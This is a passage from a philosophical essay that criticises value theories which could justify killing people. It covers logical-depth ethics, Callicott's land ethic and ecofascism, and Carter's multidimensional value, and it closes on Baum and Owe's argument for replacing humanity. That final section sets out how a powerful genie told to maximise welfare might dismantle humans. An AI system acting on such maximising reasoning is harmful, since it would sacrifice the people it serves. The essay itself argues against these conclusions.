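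The table's global figure of 60 also assumes that the depths of unrelated communities add up. In a discussion printed with his paper, Bennett says that whether a civilisation is deeper than one of its products depends partly on whether we define depth with a serial computer, which does one thing at a time, or a parallel one. A parallel computer could generate all the communities at once, so the depth of the whole would be closer to that of the deepest part, and the global view would begin to resemble the elitist one. The additive view depends on where we draw the boundaries between components. If we count the two duplicates as one component with a depth of about 10, the additive total starts at 60 instead of 70, and the plan that raises the third community to 55 becomes an improvement. It is hard to believe that the wrongness of killing a whole community could depend on where we draw these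 boundaries.

The global view is holistic in a way Moore would recognise, because the depth of a whole can also exceed the sum of the depths of its parts. Bennett describes combining a deep string with a random one, bit by bit, into a new string. The random string and the new one are each almost certainly shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly recover the deep string, so the pair is deep. Similarly, one village might have an encrypted archive and another the key. Destroying either village would then destroy the archive's value, however little each village was worth without the other.

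A maximiser must also consider options that kill nobody. Vidal and Delahaye point out that sharing information takes few resources, whereas one person's use of oil leaves less for others. The planner could therefore send the third community everything the duplicates know and leave them in peace. There is a case for killing them only if the third community is held back by a lack of land, wealth or energy. Vidal and Delahaye also say that keeping copies can help later creation, so it may be best to destroy nothing. The second duplicate would be useful if a plague struck the first, and the two might become different over time, but this reasoning protects the second duplicate's people only as a spare.

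### What a death takes away

Real communities are never exact duplicates, because the people in them differ. Vidal and Delahaye rely on this when they call killing a bad action. They say each person's depth is "clearly very high" even if nobody can measure it precisely. They also consider hurting people bad, because it makes them less effective or damages their structural richness.

Bennett's account of depth makes it harder to say how much depth is lost when a person dies. He holds that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's long history, so much of a person's depth also exists in her neighbours and in any blade of grass. Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge a related difficulty in deciding whether a person's history starts at her birth, at the origin of life or even at the origin of the universe. If it starts at the origin of life, she is very deep, but so is every other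 living thing. Starting at her birth gives her less depth, though a larger share of it is hers alone.

If depth is what matters, even a person's uniqueness may add little to her value. Much of what makes one person different from another is accidental, such as which genes she inherited and whom she met. Accidents add information, but not necessarily depth. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with the output of a deterministic program, and says the resulting complex objects would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth. A proof that someone spent thirty years constructing might add more to her value than these accidents do.

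Death does not destroy depth at once either. When an audience member asked about a bacterial culture that had just died, Bennett answered that it was probably still "pretty deep" and would become shallow only as it decayed. He lists a dead body among the things that seem complex although they no longer do anything. He called a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside the hotel trivial and worthless, but he thought it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer, because a pull-tab is so implausible without a long evolution behind it. The Alhambra, he said, is deeper than a beer-can top, "but maybe not much". He suggested that little depth is ever destroyed.

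None of this is a problem for Bennett, who was proposing a measure for physics. It is a serious problem for an ethics that uses his measure, since a civilisation's litter might preserve most of the depth that its destruction was supposed to remove. Vidal and Delahaye can answer that a living person, unlike a pull-tab or a corpse, goes on producing complexity, so killing her violates the duties to augment and promote it even if her body remains deep for a while. On this view, killing her is wrong mainly because it prevents what she would have produced. Zenil applies this reasoning to someone who can save either an older adult or a child, but not both. The theory favours the child, because the adult may already have made most of the contribution he will ever make. Zenil also thinks that killing a neighbour might raise or lower the world's depth, depending on the neighbour.

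Vidal and Delahaye also concede that a strict application of their ethics would, at first sight, give a genius more value than an average person. They resist this because we generally assume that all human lives have equal value, and because denying it would seem to create serious social and political difficulties. They therefore recommend equal rights for everyone, which they think fits best with democracy and so with "global social efficiency". On this argument, people have equal rights because societies work better when they do. If a society worked better with fewer rights for its less gifted members, the same argument would support taking rights away from them. Someone who regards equal rights as constraints on the pursuit of efficiency would have no reason to accept that conclusion.

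They also weigh outcomes when they discuss murderers. They say that a murderer, though a complex organism like everyone else, has destroyed organised complexity and would endanger more if left free. But executing him is "not the best solution either", because it would destroy his own structure, so society should try to preserve both itself and the murderer. This is humane, but it is a judgement about the best available outcome, and a settlement too poor to maintain a prison might reach a different one. They treat the murderer's responsibility as a separate question, so his guilt is not what justifies restraining him. The same reasoning would apply to an equally dangerous innocent person, such as the carrier of a deadly disease.

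Vidal and Delahaye are most explicit about dictatorship. They say that if we compare a dictatorship and a democracy of about equal complexity, we should ask which is better at preserving and increasing complexity. If totalitarian societies proved better at this, "they should be preferred". Vidal and Delahaye believe the opposite is true, since democracies seem more favourable to diversity, art, science and human flourishing. They may well be right, but a prisoner in a labour camp would have a complaint even if they were wrong. Their defence of equal rights relies on the same belief about which societies work best, so if that belief were false, their defences of democracy and equal rights would both fail.

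Depth also does not distinguish joy from misery. Vidal and Delahaye explain pleasure and pain as products of evolution that help organisms survive, and they value happiness partly because happy people build richer lives and relationships. Their theory gives no reason to prefer a happy community to a wretched one that is equally deep and creative.

### Deep but mindless

The digits of pi are a harder test, because no mind is involved. Vidal and Delahaye say that they are deep. Bennett says only that the second million digits might be, since nobody has proved that no small, fast program can generate them. The test does not depend on pi, because Bennett also describes strings that are provably deep by construction, although computing one would take too long for any physical process.

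Suppose a machine could use a village's land and electricity to generate and store a string deeper than the village itself. No one would read or use the string. The elitist view favours the machine if the string would be the deepest thing in the world, and the additive view favours it if the string would be deeper than everything lost with the village. Most people would say that the string is worth nothing compared with the villagers, and that making it longer would not change that.

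Zenil gives the real example of Bitcoin mining, in which computers perform vast calculations that increase the depth of the world while using electricity for no benefit that he can see. Vidal and Delahaye mention Bitcoin's public ledger approvingly, as a practical link between depth and intrinsic value. They could still defend the village by saying that people will create more complexity in the long run than any machine that calculates digits. But Zenil observes that if something else became more efficient at producing depth, humans might become irrelevant to the theory. He also complains that its defenders can answer almost any counterexample by saying that we cannot foresee how depth will grow. If we cannot foresee that, the theory's defenders can never assure the villagers that they are safe.

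A measure that ignores minds has some appeal, because nobody knows how to tell from a complete physical description of a system whether it is conscious. Bennett, in *Using algorithmic information to evade the hard problem of consciousness in cosmology*, proposes to avoid this difficulty by using algorithmic information when asking which systems have rights. This would be useful if we met beings very unlike ourselves. But a measure that avoids the question of consciousness is likely to assign value to some things that have none, and pi seems to be one of them.

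One could change the measure. Vidal and Delahaye call logical depth suitable "at least in a first approximation" and allow that other conceptions of complexity might support other ethics. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) gives an independent reason to look for another measure. Some highly organised objects may have low logical depth because their organisation shows up in the amount of information they contain, not in the time needed to produce it. But anyone who adjusts the measure until pi scores low and people score high is relying on a prior belief that people matter more, so the measure cannot be the reason for that belief.

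Some critics in online discussions think that formally defining complexity and maximising it would fill the universe with noise, fractals or something equally dull. Others say that people value particular things that happen to be complex, such as friendship and art, and that pursuing complexity itself is a mistake. Vidal and Delahaye partly answer this by suggesting that somebody who prefers airport novels might still save the last copy of a Nobel prize-winner's novel if one of the two had to be destroyed. This is plausible, but people may want to save the better book because they think someone will read it one day.

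*Measuring Complexity* raises a different doubt. A cow is about as deep as a condor, but a billion other cows share its DNA patterns, so the last California condor would be far harder to replace. Anyone who wants a meal or a jacket will still prefer the cow. Deep things tend to be valuable because people can often reuse them, but depth measures how hard a thing is to produce, and being hard to produce does not make it valuable. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that a cow's usefulness is only instrumental value, and that the condor has more value for its own sake. They would still have to explain why a long and difficult history should make something good, since such a history can also produce a weapon.

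Nobody can compute logical depth exactly, which might seem to help the villagers. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, so one cannot in general identify the shortest program for a string. As a result, according to Bennett's 2012 essay, one can prove with enormous effort that a deep object is deep, but one cannot prove that a shallow object is shallow. Vidal and Delahaye do not regard uncomputability as a fundamental obstacle, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable too and people still approximate it in practical work such as spam filtering. Doty and Moser's *Feasible Depth* defines weaker versions of depth that still obey a slow growth law.

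A planner who cannot prove that a community is shallow has some reason to leave it alone. But if she knows what produced it, she can usually set an upper limit on its depth, because a process that a computer could simulate in a given time is unlikely to have produced anything much deeper than that time allows. In the near-copy case, she does not need to know either community's depth, because if the two really are duplicates, the second adds almost nothing to the whole, however deep the first is.

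Estimates can also go wrong in the other direction, because nobody can search through every fast program. Nineteenth-century mathematicians spent years compiling tables of prime numbers. Vidal and Delahaye say that keeping such tables made sense until computers could regenerate them quickly, and that we may now delete them. If a community's value were its depth, a clever enough discovery could lower our estimate of that value in the same way, even though nothing about its members had changed.

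### From a cosmic trend to a value

Smith (2014), in *Manifest Complexity*, also suggests that complexity might be the ultimate foundation of ethics, but he would forbid the planner's scheme. Smith, a philosopher writing about life beyond Earth, attributes full intrinsic value to beings that combine reason, culture and a flexible social life. He holds that all such beings deserve equal treatment and that nobody may use them merely as means to ends that are not their own. Killing an alien of this kind could be right only where killing a human would be. On his view, the people in the duplicate community have the same standing as those in the third, so the planner may not kill them to enrich it.

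His view is much less protective of other living things. Animals that could take part in a society without understanding its ethics have lesser intrinsic value. Killing them for sport is wrong, but killing one might be obligatory if it significantly advanced science. Plants and microbes have only instrumental value, so any bacteria on Mars would not by themselves be a reason to forgo a human colony, and nobody could justify killing settlers to save a forest's plants.

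Smith offers two arguments for giving reasoning, social and cultural beings this status. In the first, which borrows from Kant, he argues that reason, culture and flexible social life tend to evolve together, so any creature able to think about ethics would probably have all three. It would also agree that beings like itself come first. Smith thinks this agreement is as close to objectivity as we can get, though he does not claim that it proves anything about a moral reality independent of minds. But every judge belongs to the group that the judgement favours. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that reasoning beings must value one another, which is not a reason to value complexity.

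Smith's second argument, which he adapts from Aristotle, concerns complexity. Aristotle held that everything people do aims ultimately at happiness. Sally may go to work for money, but she wants money for the sake of happiness, not the other way round. Smith suggests that life as a whole may similarly aim at ever greater complexity. Complex cells, many-celled bodies, societies and language each made far more diversity possible when they evolved. Beings with reason, culture and society may be the best means of continuing this development, which would be a further reason to value them.

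Smith calls this idea "highly speculative", and he takes seriously the standard objection that no description of how the world is can show how it ought to be. The objection seems right here. Aristotle began with people's purposes and asked what they all have in common. A lineage of bacteria that becomes more complex over millions of years has no purpose in doing so, and "aim" therefore means something different when we apply it to evolution.

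The universe also has a general trend towards disorder. Smith notes that living things run counter to it, and that some lineages become simpler, as when an organism turns into a parasite. He reasonably answers that a global trend can have local exceptions. But if being a general trend were enough to make something good, we would have more reason to call disorder good than complexity, because the trend towards disorder is more general. We can choose complexity over disorder only if we already think complexity is better. The trend towards complexity may also end. In a simple computer model that Bennett describes, depth rises for a long time and then disappears, as evidence of the system's history is gradually lost. It would be strange to conclude that complexity was good while the trend lasted and stopped being good when it reversed.

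In *Cosmocultural Evolution*, Lupisella surveys several ways in which culture might matter to the universe. Some scientists think the universe has a built-in direction towards life or complexity. Lupisella distinguishes this view from a "bootstrapped" universe, where evolution has no purpose but meaning and value appear when cultural beings do. If value arises this way, eliminating everyone capable of valuing anything to make what remained more complex would be self-defeating. But this would not rule out sacrificing some of these beings for others, or replacing all of them with new ones.

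Smith's second argument is also in tension with his ban on using people merely as means. If cultural beings matter because they are the best means of producing complexity, anything that produced it better would have a stronger claim. The ban would be safer if it rested on his first argument alone. He also holds that moral value belongs first to groups and only indirectly to individuals. He says a castaway who will never see another person keeps the full value of the species, partly because our sympathies are not precise enough to exclude her, but mainly because a group that abandoned its unproductive members would give everyone less reason to belong to it. The individual's protection therefore depends on what is good for the group, as it does in the case for equal rights in *Universal Ethics*.

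Vidal and Delahaye's argument does not depend on the trend. They leave open how far evolution should inspire ethics, and argue mainly that their theory supports values people already hold, such as the wrongness of killing and the importance of endangered species, art and science. This is a respectable way to defend a moral theory, but it means that implausible verdicts count against the theory. Applied strictly, the theory would rank a genius above everybody else, but they set that ranking aside to keep equal rights. Most people would also want to set aside its verdict on the duplicate community.

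## Holistic environmental ethics and the charge of ecofascism

Environmental philosophers were arguing about whether a theory of value could call for mass killing long before anyone suggested maximising logical depth. Their dispute centres on the land ethic, which the American conservationist Aldo Leopold sketched in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). Leopold held that an act is right if it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong if it tends otherwise. This community includes the soils, waters, plants and animals of a place, as well as its people, who belong to it as plain members and citizens rather than conquerors.

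J. Baird Callicott, in *The land ethic*, traces this idea to Charles Darwin. Darwin thought that early humans survived by cooperating, and that morality began as rules that held a group together, since no tribe could last if its members routinely robbed and murdered one another. As tribes merged into nations, people extended the rules to more and more strangers. Leopold added the ecological point that we depend on soils, waters, plants and animals much as members of a community depend on one another, so he thought we should extend our ethics to them.

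Leopold asked for respect both for the other members of the biotic community and for the community itself. Callicott points out that Leopold gradually stops mentioning the members in his essay, and that his test of right and wrong mentions only the community. Read literally, the test allows any treatment of a member, human or not, that is good for the community.

### The highest good

Callicott, who has done more than anyone else to turn Leopold's sketch into a theory, at first came close to accepting this. In *Animal Liberation* (1980), he called the good of the biotic community "the ultimate measure" of whether actions are right or wrong. He contrasted the land ethic with the animal liberation movement, which objects to the suffering of each individual animal. Under the land ethic, hunters may have a duty to shoot deer where overpopulation damages everything else, while the rare lynx deserves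 special care even though it toys cruelly with its prey. Honey bees also have a stronger claim on us than rabbits, which have richer minds but matter less to the economy of nature.

Callicott applied the same reasoning to people, writing that the moral worth of individuals, explicitly including human individuals, depends on their relation to the whole. He suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for the difference in size, and described the four billion people then alive as a disaster for the biotic community. He thought one could measure how far modern environmentalism values nature for its own sake by the extent of its misanthropy. He mentioned the writer Edward Abbey, who said he would sooner shoot a man than a snake, though Callicott allowed that Abbey might only have been making a point about human numbers.

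Some readers would say that a theory like this hardly deserves to be called an ethic. Callicott answered that Plato's ethic had the same structure. Plato put the good of the city above the happiness of any citizen, much as we put the health of a body above the comfort of its parts. Exercise wears out some of our cells, and we don't think this wrongs them. The comparison shows that a great philosopher held such a view but gives it little support, because citizens, unlike cells, have lives that matter to them. Callicott's own list of what Plato would do for his city includes killing infants born without the state's permission and withholding medicine from the chronically ill.

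### From deer to people

Critics turned all this into a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a theory by deriving something unacceptable from it.

1. An act is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community.
2. Human beings are plain members of that community, so the test applies to them as it does to every other member.
3. When deer become so numerous that they threaten the community, it is right to cull them.
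4. Human beings now threaten the community far more than deer do.

Therefore, it is right to cull human beings.

Tom Regan, in a 1983 book on animal rights, objected to sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole and called the idea "environmental fascism". He believed that many animals have rights, so his objection covered the sacrifice of animals such as deer as well as humans. William Aiken wrote in 1984 that, from the land ethic's point of view, enormous losses of human life would be good and our species would have a duty "to eliminate 90 per cent of our numbers". At the time this would have meant more than four billion deaths. As Hassan (2021) makes clear in *Inherit the Wasteland*, Aiken was stating what he took an extreme form of holism to prescribe, not recommending it, and critics offer such implications as a reason to reject the theory.

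The duty that Aiken describes goes beyond what Leopold wrote. Many acts tend to preserve a biotic community, from planting trees to having fewer children, and Leopold does not say that we must choose whichever preserves it most. His view implies a duty to cull people only if we add a requirement to bring about the best outcome. Even without that requirement, his view seems to permit a cull, which is also objectionable.

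Requiring the best outcome also means comparing a cull with the alternatives. Wildlife managers shoot deer because they cannot persuade them to move away or have fewer fawns. People can be persuaded to move or have fewer children, and an attempt to kill most of humanity would probably cause wars that damaged forests. A holist can therefore say that culling people would almost never be the best way to protect nature. But the imaginary case of the cull rules out every peaceful alternative, so anyone who treats Leopold's test as the only test has to approve of the killing.

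### Which community comes first

In his later work, Callicott agrees that a theory with these implications would be monstrous, but he denies that the land ethic has them. Leopold described the stages of moral development as "accretions", each adding to the last. Callicott argues that our duties to the biotic community therefore leave our duty to respect human rights in place, just as the duties of a citizen do not cancel those of a parent. This amounts to denying that Leopold's test is the only one. It is a large change from his 1980 position, although in *My Reply* Callicott says he wrote provocatively to attract criticism, and complains about critics who quote an early essay out of context.

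Callicott offers two principles for deciding which duties come first when they conflict. Under the first, which we can call the closeness rule, duties from older and more intimate communities take precedence over duties from newer and more impersonal ones. Under the second, the strength rule, duties that answer to stronger interests take precedence over duties that answer to weaker ones. We apply the closeness rule and then check whether the strength rule confirms or overturns the result. For example, parents should normally put their own children before other people's, but they should not buy their children luxuries while children nearby have no food.

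Callicott applies the rules to Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in occupied France, who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for the Free French. The closeness rule favours staying. But his departure would only leave his mother in despair, whereas France's existence is under threat, so the strength rule overrides the closeness rule and he should go. But if his mother were Jewish, and the Nazis would send her to a concentration camp unless he stayed to hide her, he should stay.

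His environmental example is the northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the American Pacific Northwest. The closeness rule favours the loggers because they are fellow human beings. They stand to lose their jobs and a way of life, but the public can compensate and retrain them. Nobody can make up for the extinction of the owl or the disappearance of the forest, either of which could happen. The strength rule therefore overrides the closeness rule, and a voter should support restrictions on logging.

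### The cull, worked through

Suppose the authorities apply these rules to the cull. As members of the human community, they have a duty to respect the settlers' rights, and as members of the biotic community, a duty to preserve the forest. Closeness favours the settlers, because people recognised duties to other humans long before they recognised any to forests.

The authorities must then ask whether losing the forest would be serious enough to override this verdict. Killing the settlers would end their lives, while sparing them would destroy the forest and the species that live only there. If the settlers' lives are at least as important as the forest's survival, the verdict based on closeness stands and killing them is wrong. If the forest's survival is more important, the authorities must kill them.

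Callicott clearly means his rules to protect the settlers. He says that if we had to choose between felling millions of 400-year-old trees and killing thousands of 40-year-old loggers, the loggers' lives would come first. But new trees can grow as long as their species and their forest survive, so this is not quite the choice in the cull. Callicott calls the extinction of a species and the destruction of a whole forest community the environmental equivalents of genocide and holocaust. Most people think it can be right to kill to stop a genocide, so anyone who took the comparison at face value might well conclude that the forest's survival overrides the settlers' claim.

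Sartre's example of the young man does not help Callicott much either. Callicott lets the mother's life outweigh her son's service to France, but one soldier makes almost no difference to whether France survives, whereas killing the settlers would certainly save the forest.

It is also unclear what a forest's interests could be. In his *Reply* (1990) to a review of his work by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, Callicott denied that biological communities have interests at all. If they have none, the strength rule protects the settlers, but it may also protect the loggers, who at least have an interest in their jobs. Callicott's case for the owls depends on the extinction of their species, so it can't easily rest on the interests of individual owls. He later says that he uses the word "interests" in the rule only for lack of a better one, so perhaps he means something like importance.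 The rule would then be to prefer whatever is more important, which leaves open whether a forest is more important than the people destroying it.

One could settle the matter by adding a rule that only other human lives can outweigh a human life. This would save the settlers, but the rule does not follow from the other two. It also has much the same drawback as giving persons absolute priority, since saving a single life would justify destroying the last habitat of a species.

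### What remains of the holism

Y. S. Lo objects that repairs like Callicott's give up holism. As Hassan presents the problem, Callicott protects individuals with ideas foreign to a theory about wholes. Holists must therefore either change their theory beyond recognition or accept that the good of the whole can override even people's most significant interests.

The charge is fair against Callicott's 1980 theory. If the good of the biotic community is the ultimate measure of right and wrong, no independent duty to respect human rights can override it. But a holist about value need not treat that good as the ultimate measure. Callicott can also deny that he has borrowed anything, because he derives both human rights and duties to the land from membership of a community. He has, however, lost the simple test that settled what to do without further weighing.

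Eric Katz argued in 1985 that only one kind of holism leads to ecofascism. If we think of nature as an organism, only the whole deserves moral consideration, and its parts matter for what they do. Katz saw that this permits, or even requires, replacing one part with another as long as the whole works equally well. Suppose the settlers' only useful role in the forest is to keep some clearings open, and grazing animals would do this just as well. On the organism model, nothing of value is lost if the animals replace the settlers. If we think of nature as a community instead, its members deserve consideration as individuals too. Katz thought this model was closer to Leopold's view.

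The organism model has also lost most of its scientific support. Callicott admits in *My Reply* that in the 1970s he was sympathetic to the idea that biotic communities were superorganisms. Ecologists have since moved towards the view that these apparently unified communities are collections of species, each responding separately to moisture, soil and temperature. If they are right, a person in a forest is even less like a cell in a body than a citizen in a state is.

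The settlers could still be sacrificed without the organism model, because human communities sometimes demand that their members die for them. Callicott himself lists military service among a citizen's duties. A community can show consideration for individuals and still sacrifice them if its needs are great enough. Katz's distinction therefore rules out treating people as mere parts, but we still need a rule for weighing them against the whole.

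The new ecology also made Leopold's test hard to apply, because it is hard to preserve the stability of something that is always changing. Callicott therefore revised the test so that an act is right if it disturbs the biotic community only on a normal scale of space and time. This explains why extinctions at the present rate are wrong even though extinction itself is natural. But the settlers' expansion fails the revised test because it is driving species to extinction abnormally fast, whereas shooting the settlers might pass, since it might disturb the forest no more than a bad storm. Their protection therefore has to come entirely from the duty to respect human rights.

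*Callicottian Land Ethic's Morally Conservative and Totalitarian Implications* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Ethics*, argues that even this protection is too weak. It describes Callicott's theory as so strongly collectivist that it gives too little weight to human rights, and argues that the theory also exaggerates the harm that social and political reforms do. These faults are serious, according to the paper, though not overtly fascist. They could arise because, if moral rules exist to hold communities together, people who want to free a mistreated minority have to explain why the upheaval is worth it, when the minority's complaint ought to be enough. The paper concludes that Roberta Millstein's interpretation of Leopold, which gives moral significance to individuals as well as collectives, is better but also needs more work to avoid the conservative implications.

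### Coercion and fascism

Hassan distinguishes two ideas that people in this debate call "fascism". Ecofascism, as defined above, restricts fundamental rights, such as the rights to life, free movement and reproduction, for the good of the environment. He uses "Green Fascism" for a fuller ideology that typically adds the supposed bond between a race and its homeland, the glorification of struggle, and rule by a strong leader.

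Zimmerman (2004), in *Ecofascism*, describes Walther Schoenichen as someone who held the full ecofascist ideology. Schoenichen was a German conservationist who admired America's national parks and argued for sustainable industry and the protection of endangered species. Much of what he wrote could appear in an environmental magazine today. But he also welcomed the Nazis, and in 1934 he published a book that based nature protection on "blood and soil". Zimmerman finds no far-right ideology in Schoenichen's 1954 book on nature protection, and thinks his ecological ideas can stand without that ideology.

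Hassan is right that holism about ecosystems does not imply Green Fascism. If every human being is a plain member of the biotic community, no race has a special claim to any part of it. But on Zimmerman's description, fascists see the state as an organism and the people as its organs, and they require individuals to give up their own interests for the whole. Callicott's comparison of citizens with cells has the same structure, although his whole is a different one and he gives no race a special place in it.

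Hassan's main argument is that people who care only about human beings will soon have to accept similar coercion. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so the longer governments wait, the harsher the measures they will need. He cites a 2019 report by the UN Environment Programme, which found that if serious action had begun in 2010, countries could have limited warming to 2°C by cutting emissions by 0.7 per cent a year, or to 1.5°C by cutting them by 3.3 per cent. If they started in 2020, the cuts needed were 2.7 and 7.6 per cent a year.

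He also argues that people are unlikely to make such cuts voluntarily. Each person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate, so each person does better by continuing to pollute, whatever everyone else does. The benefits of restraint also go largely to future generations, who cannot repay anyone for it. If voluntary action fails and the collapse of the biosphere would be a catastrophe for humanity, a human-centred ethics, like holism, will eventually justify overriding fundamental rights. Hassan concludes that the charge of ecofascism is no longer a reason to prefer human-centred ethics to holism. He does not advocate such coercion, and he thinks the danger of it is a reason to accept mild restrictions now.

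This is a good argument for acting early, but a much weaker one for holism. Hassan's definition of a restriction covers everything from opt-in incentives, such as tax breaks for people who recycle, which override nobody's rights, to mass killing. A human-centred theory might support rationing, or limits on where people can live, without supporting anything like the cull.

The two kinds of theory also set different limits on coercion. Suppose one policy to protect nature would kill 1,000 people but prevent the deaths of 5,000 others, and another would kill 1,000 people to save a forest on which only 200 lives depend. A maximiser who values only human lives would accept the first policy and reject the second. A holist who thought the forest valuable enough would accept both. Hassan's argument concerns policies like the first, which are good for people on the whole, while the critics of holism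 were worried about policies like the second.

Some people who care only about human beings would reject even the first policy, because they believe in side constraints. Hassan replies that even Robert Nozick, whose theory of rights is among the strictest, would allow violations to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Nozick raises this possibility in a footnote but largely avoids the question. Even if he had allowed such violations, a constraint that gives way when the alternative is the collapse of civilisation would still protect people in ordinary cases, including the settlers, since losing one forest would not be a catastrophe on that scale.

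Hassan's argument therefore extends part of the problem to human-centred maximisers, who may also have to kill some people for the sake of others. This gives us a reason to doubt maximising, but it does not defend holism, because it makes killing people for the sake of a forest no more acceptable.

### Saving nature or feeding people

Conflicts between people and nature are usually less dramatic than the cull. In his 1996 essay "Feeding People versus Saving Nature?", Rolston claimed that saving nature should sometimes come first. Suppose a government protects a reserve that contains the last large population of a rare animal, and hungry families nearby want to farm the land.

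Rich societies build concert halls with money that could have bought food, and few people think this is always wrong. If it can be permissible to spend money on music while others are hungry, it is hard to see why it could never be permissible to spend it on protecting tigers. But a government that fences off a reserve uses force to stop people from feeding themselves, which is closer to killing them than failing to give to charity is.

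Under Callicott's rules, the answer depends on what else the government does. The rule that gives priority to closer communities favours the families. If the government gives them food and other land, they lose only a particular livelihood, as the loggers did, and the survival of the species can outweigh that loss. If nobody feeds them, their lives are at stake, and the case begins to resemble the cull. The government could then make its policy much easier to defend by paying for the families' food, so it cannot simply blame the conflict on nature. People who live far away and want the animals to survive could share the cost.

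Robin Attfield and Andrew Brennan responded to Rolston in a 1998 issue of the journal *Environmental Values*. Attfield was particularly disturbed by talk of surplus human beings as a "cancer" on the Earth, a comparison that, according to Hassan, Rolston had either made or approved of. If every life above a certain number is an evil, Attfield argued, there must be some virtue in letting people die, and perhaps in speeding the process. A government might defend the reserve as a way to save a species and still regard the families' hunger as a terrible harm. But if it regarded the families themselves as part of a disease, their deaths would count in favour of the policy, and it would have no reason to look for a way to feed them.

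Attfield also feared that subjecting the value of human life to holistic calculation could lead to racist or fascist outcomes, and that such thinking makes people reluctant to show solidarity with the vulnerable. Both he and Brennan raised the charge of misanthropy. Hassan answers that this is a psychological claim that critics need evidence for, and that someone who puts ecosystems before people has no obvious reason to put one race before another. The charge assumes what it is supposed to prove if "misanthropy" just means refusing to give human interests absolute priority, and holism doesn't require misanthropy in the sense of hating humanity.

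Hassan's answer succeeds as a defence of the theory, but Attfield's concern for the vulnerable does not depend on anyone's prejudices. The families outside the reserve go hungry because they are poor. Wealthy people may do far more damage to the biotic community, but they can buy food elsewhere. A policy that treats everyone as an equal member of that community can still place nearly all of its burdens on the poorest people.

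### Several values at once

Attfield's own environmental ethics gives intrinsic value to every living thing but not to ecosystems as such. On this view, a creature's good consists in developing the capacities essential to its kind. Plants grow and reproduce, most animals also move and feel, and humans can also reason and direct their own lives. He holds that more sophisticated capacities take precedence over simpler ones when they conflict, and that we ought to bring about the greatest balance of foreseeable good over bad.

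Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*, calls Attfield's theory perhaps the most impressive environmental ethic that anyone has worked out in detail, but argues that it has an absurd implication. Attfield counts the good of possible people as well as actual ones, and thinks it better to develop many people's capacities to some degree than to develop a few people's capacities fully. Carter imagines a planet with about as much food as the Earth. It could support one billion people who flourish, or 25 billion who survive but are too malnourished for their minds to develop fully. Attfield's theory seems to favour the 25 billion. If a flourishing life scores 10 and a stunted one scores 1, say, the larger population has the higher total, 25 billion to 10 billion.

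The theory also seems to require sacrificing other species to make room for these people, as long as the planet can still support them. Rare plants lack the capacities that take precedence, so the theory implies that their loss is justified. Although the theory values every living thing, following it can therefore be bad for most species and not very good for humans either.

Attfield replied that overpopulation would ruin the ecosystems people depend on and destroy countless future creatures that have value of their own. Carter thinks this is the wrong kind of reply, because a theory that avoids a terrible conclusion only through how the world happens to be would still imply it if the facts were different. The same criticism applies to a holist who says that killing people would never help the forest.

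Attfield also suggested that the interests of humans take priority only when they are "endangered", which requires that the humans already exist. Carter finds this arbitrary because it would mean that the simple interests of possible plants count in full while the greater interests of possible people do not.

He proposes instead that we stop maximising any one value. He groups our values by whether they concern human beings, creatures that can feel, living things, or wholes such as species and ecosystems. Each always counts for something, but we cannot satisfy all of them completely, so we have to make trade-offs. He compares this to trading potatoes for grapes. Someone with three potatoes might give up one for five grapes and ask twenty for the next, but refuse any number of grapes for the last, because she does not want only dessert for dinner.

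We can draw such preferences as an indifference curve, a line connecting combinations that a person thinks equally good. Let H be the level of human values and E the level of ecological values. Suppose, for illustration, that a person is indifferent between all combinations where H is above 2, E is above 1, and (H − 2)(E − 1) = 16.

| H | E | Extra E needed for each unit of H lost since the row above |
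|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | – |
| 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |

As human values become scarcer, it takes more ecological value to make up for each further unit lost, and no amount would compensate for a fall to 2. Nor could any gain in human values compensate for letting ecological value fall to 1. Carter thinks that many environmentalists have such preferences. They would not give up all natural ecosystems for any human gain, or everything human for any ecological gain. Someone with these preferences would reject Aiken's cull if it brought human values close enough to their limit of 2.

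The curve gives the settlers less protection. They are a tiny part of humanity, so killing them would barely reduce H, and while H is high, a small gain in E is enough to compensate. In the example, lowering H from 10 to 9 requires E to rise only from 3 to about 3.3. Carter objects elsewhere in the paper that classical utilitarianism has no safeguard at its core against sacrificing an individual for the majority's pleasure, and the same objection applies to a curve that measures human values as one total.

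He could avoid this by giving each settler's life a separate axis, with a limit below which no gain elsewhere could compensate for the loss. Each settler would then have much the same protection as a side constraint would give. But if someone was going to die whatever the authorities did, they could not use these limits to decide whom to save.

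## Replacing humanity with something judged better

Unlike the cull, which humanity survives however many settlers die, replacement would leave no human beings alive. Baum and Owe's Difficult Question is whether this would be justified if the replacement were better. They think it plausible, and perhaps very likely, that humans are not the best possible arrangement of matter by various moral standards. Evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if this had also made us as happy, wise or good as anything could be.

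Baum and Owe imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow, except work out what is right. If told to maximise welfare, it might take humans apart and use the material to make something capable of more welfare. Other goals could lead to the same result, so the problem is not limited to one theory of value.

### The argument for replacement

The case for answering yes combines equal weighting with maximising.

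1. A given amount of value counts the same whatever species it belongs to and wherever it occurs.
2. The replacements would produce more value than humans could from the same resources.
3. No other option, such as letting both live side by side, would produce as much.
4. The right act is the one that produces the most value.

Therefore, humans should replace themselves.

Baum defends (1) on the ground that the species, place and time anyone is born into are arbitrary coincidences. He argues that a chicken's pleasure should count as much as a human's of the same intensity and duration. He would still usually save a human before a chicken, because human lives are typically longer and may contain more good experience. But a being as far above us as we are above chickens could use the same reasoning to save one of its own before one of us.

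Premise (3) is easy to overlook. If the replacements could live on Mars and leave the Earth alone, nobody would have to die to make room for them. The argument works only if humans use something the replacements need or would cause trouble.

### Meeting a more advanced civilisation

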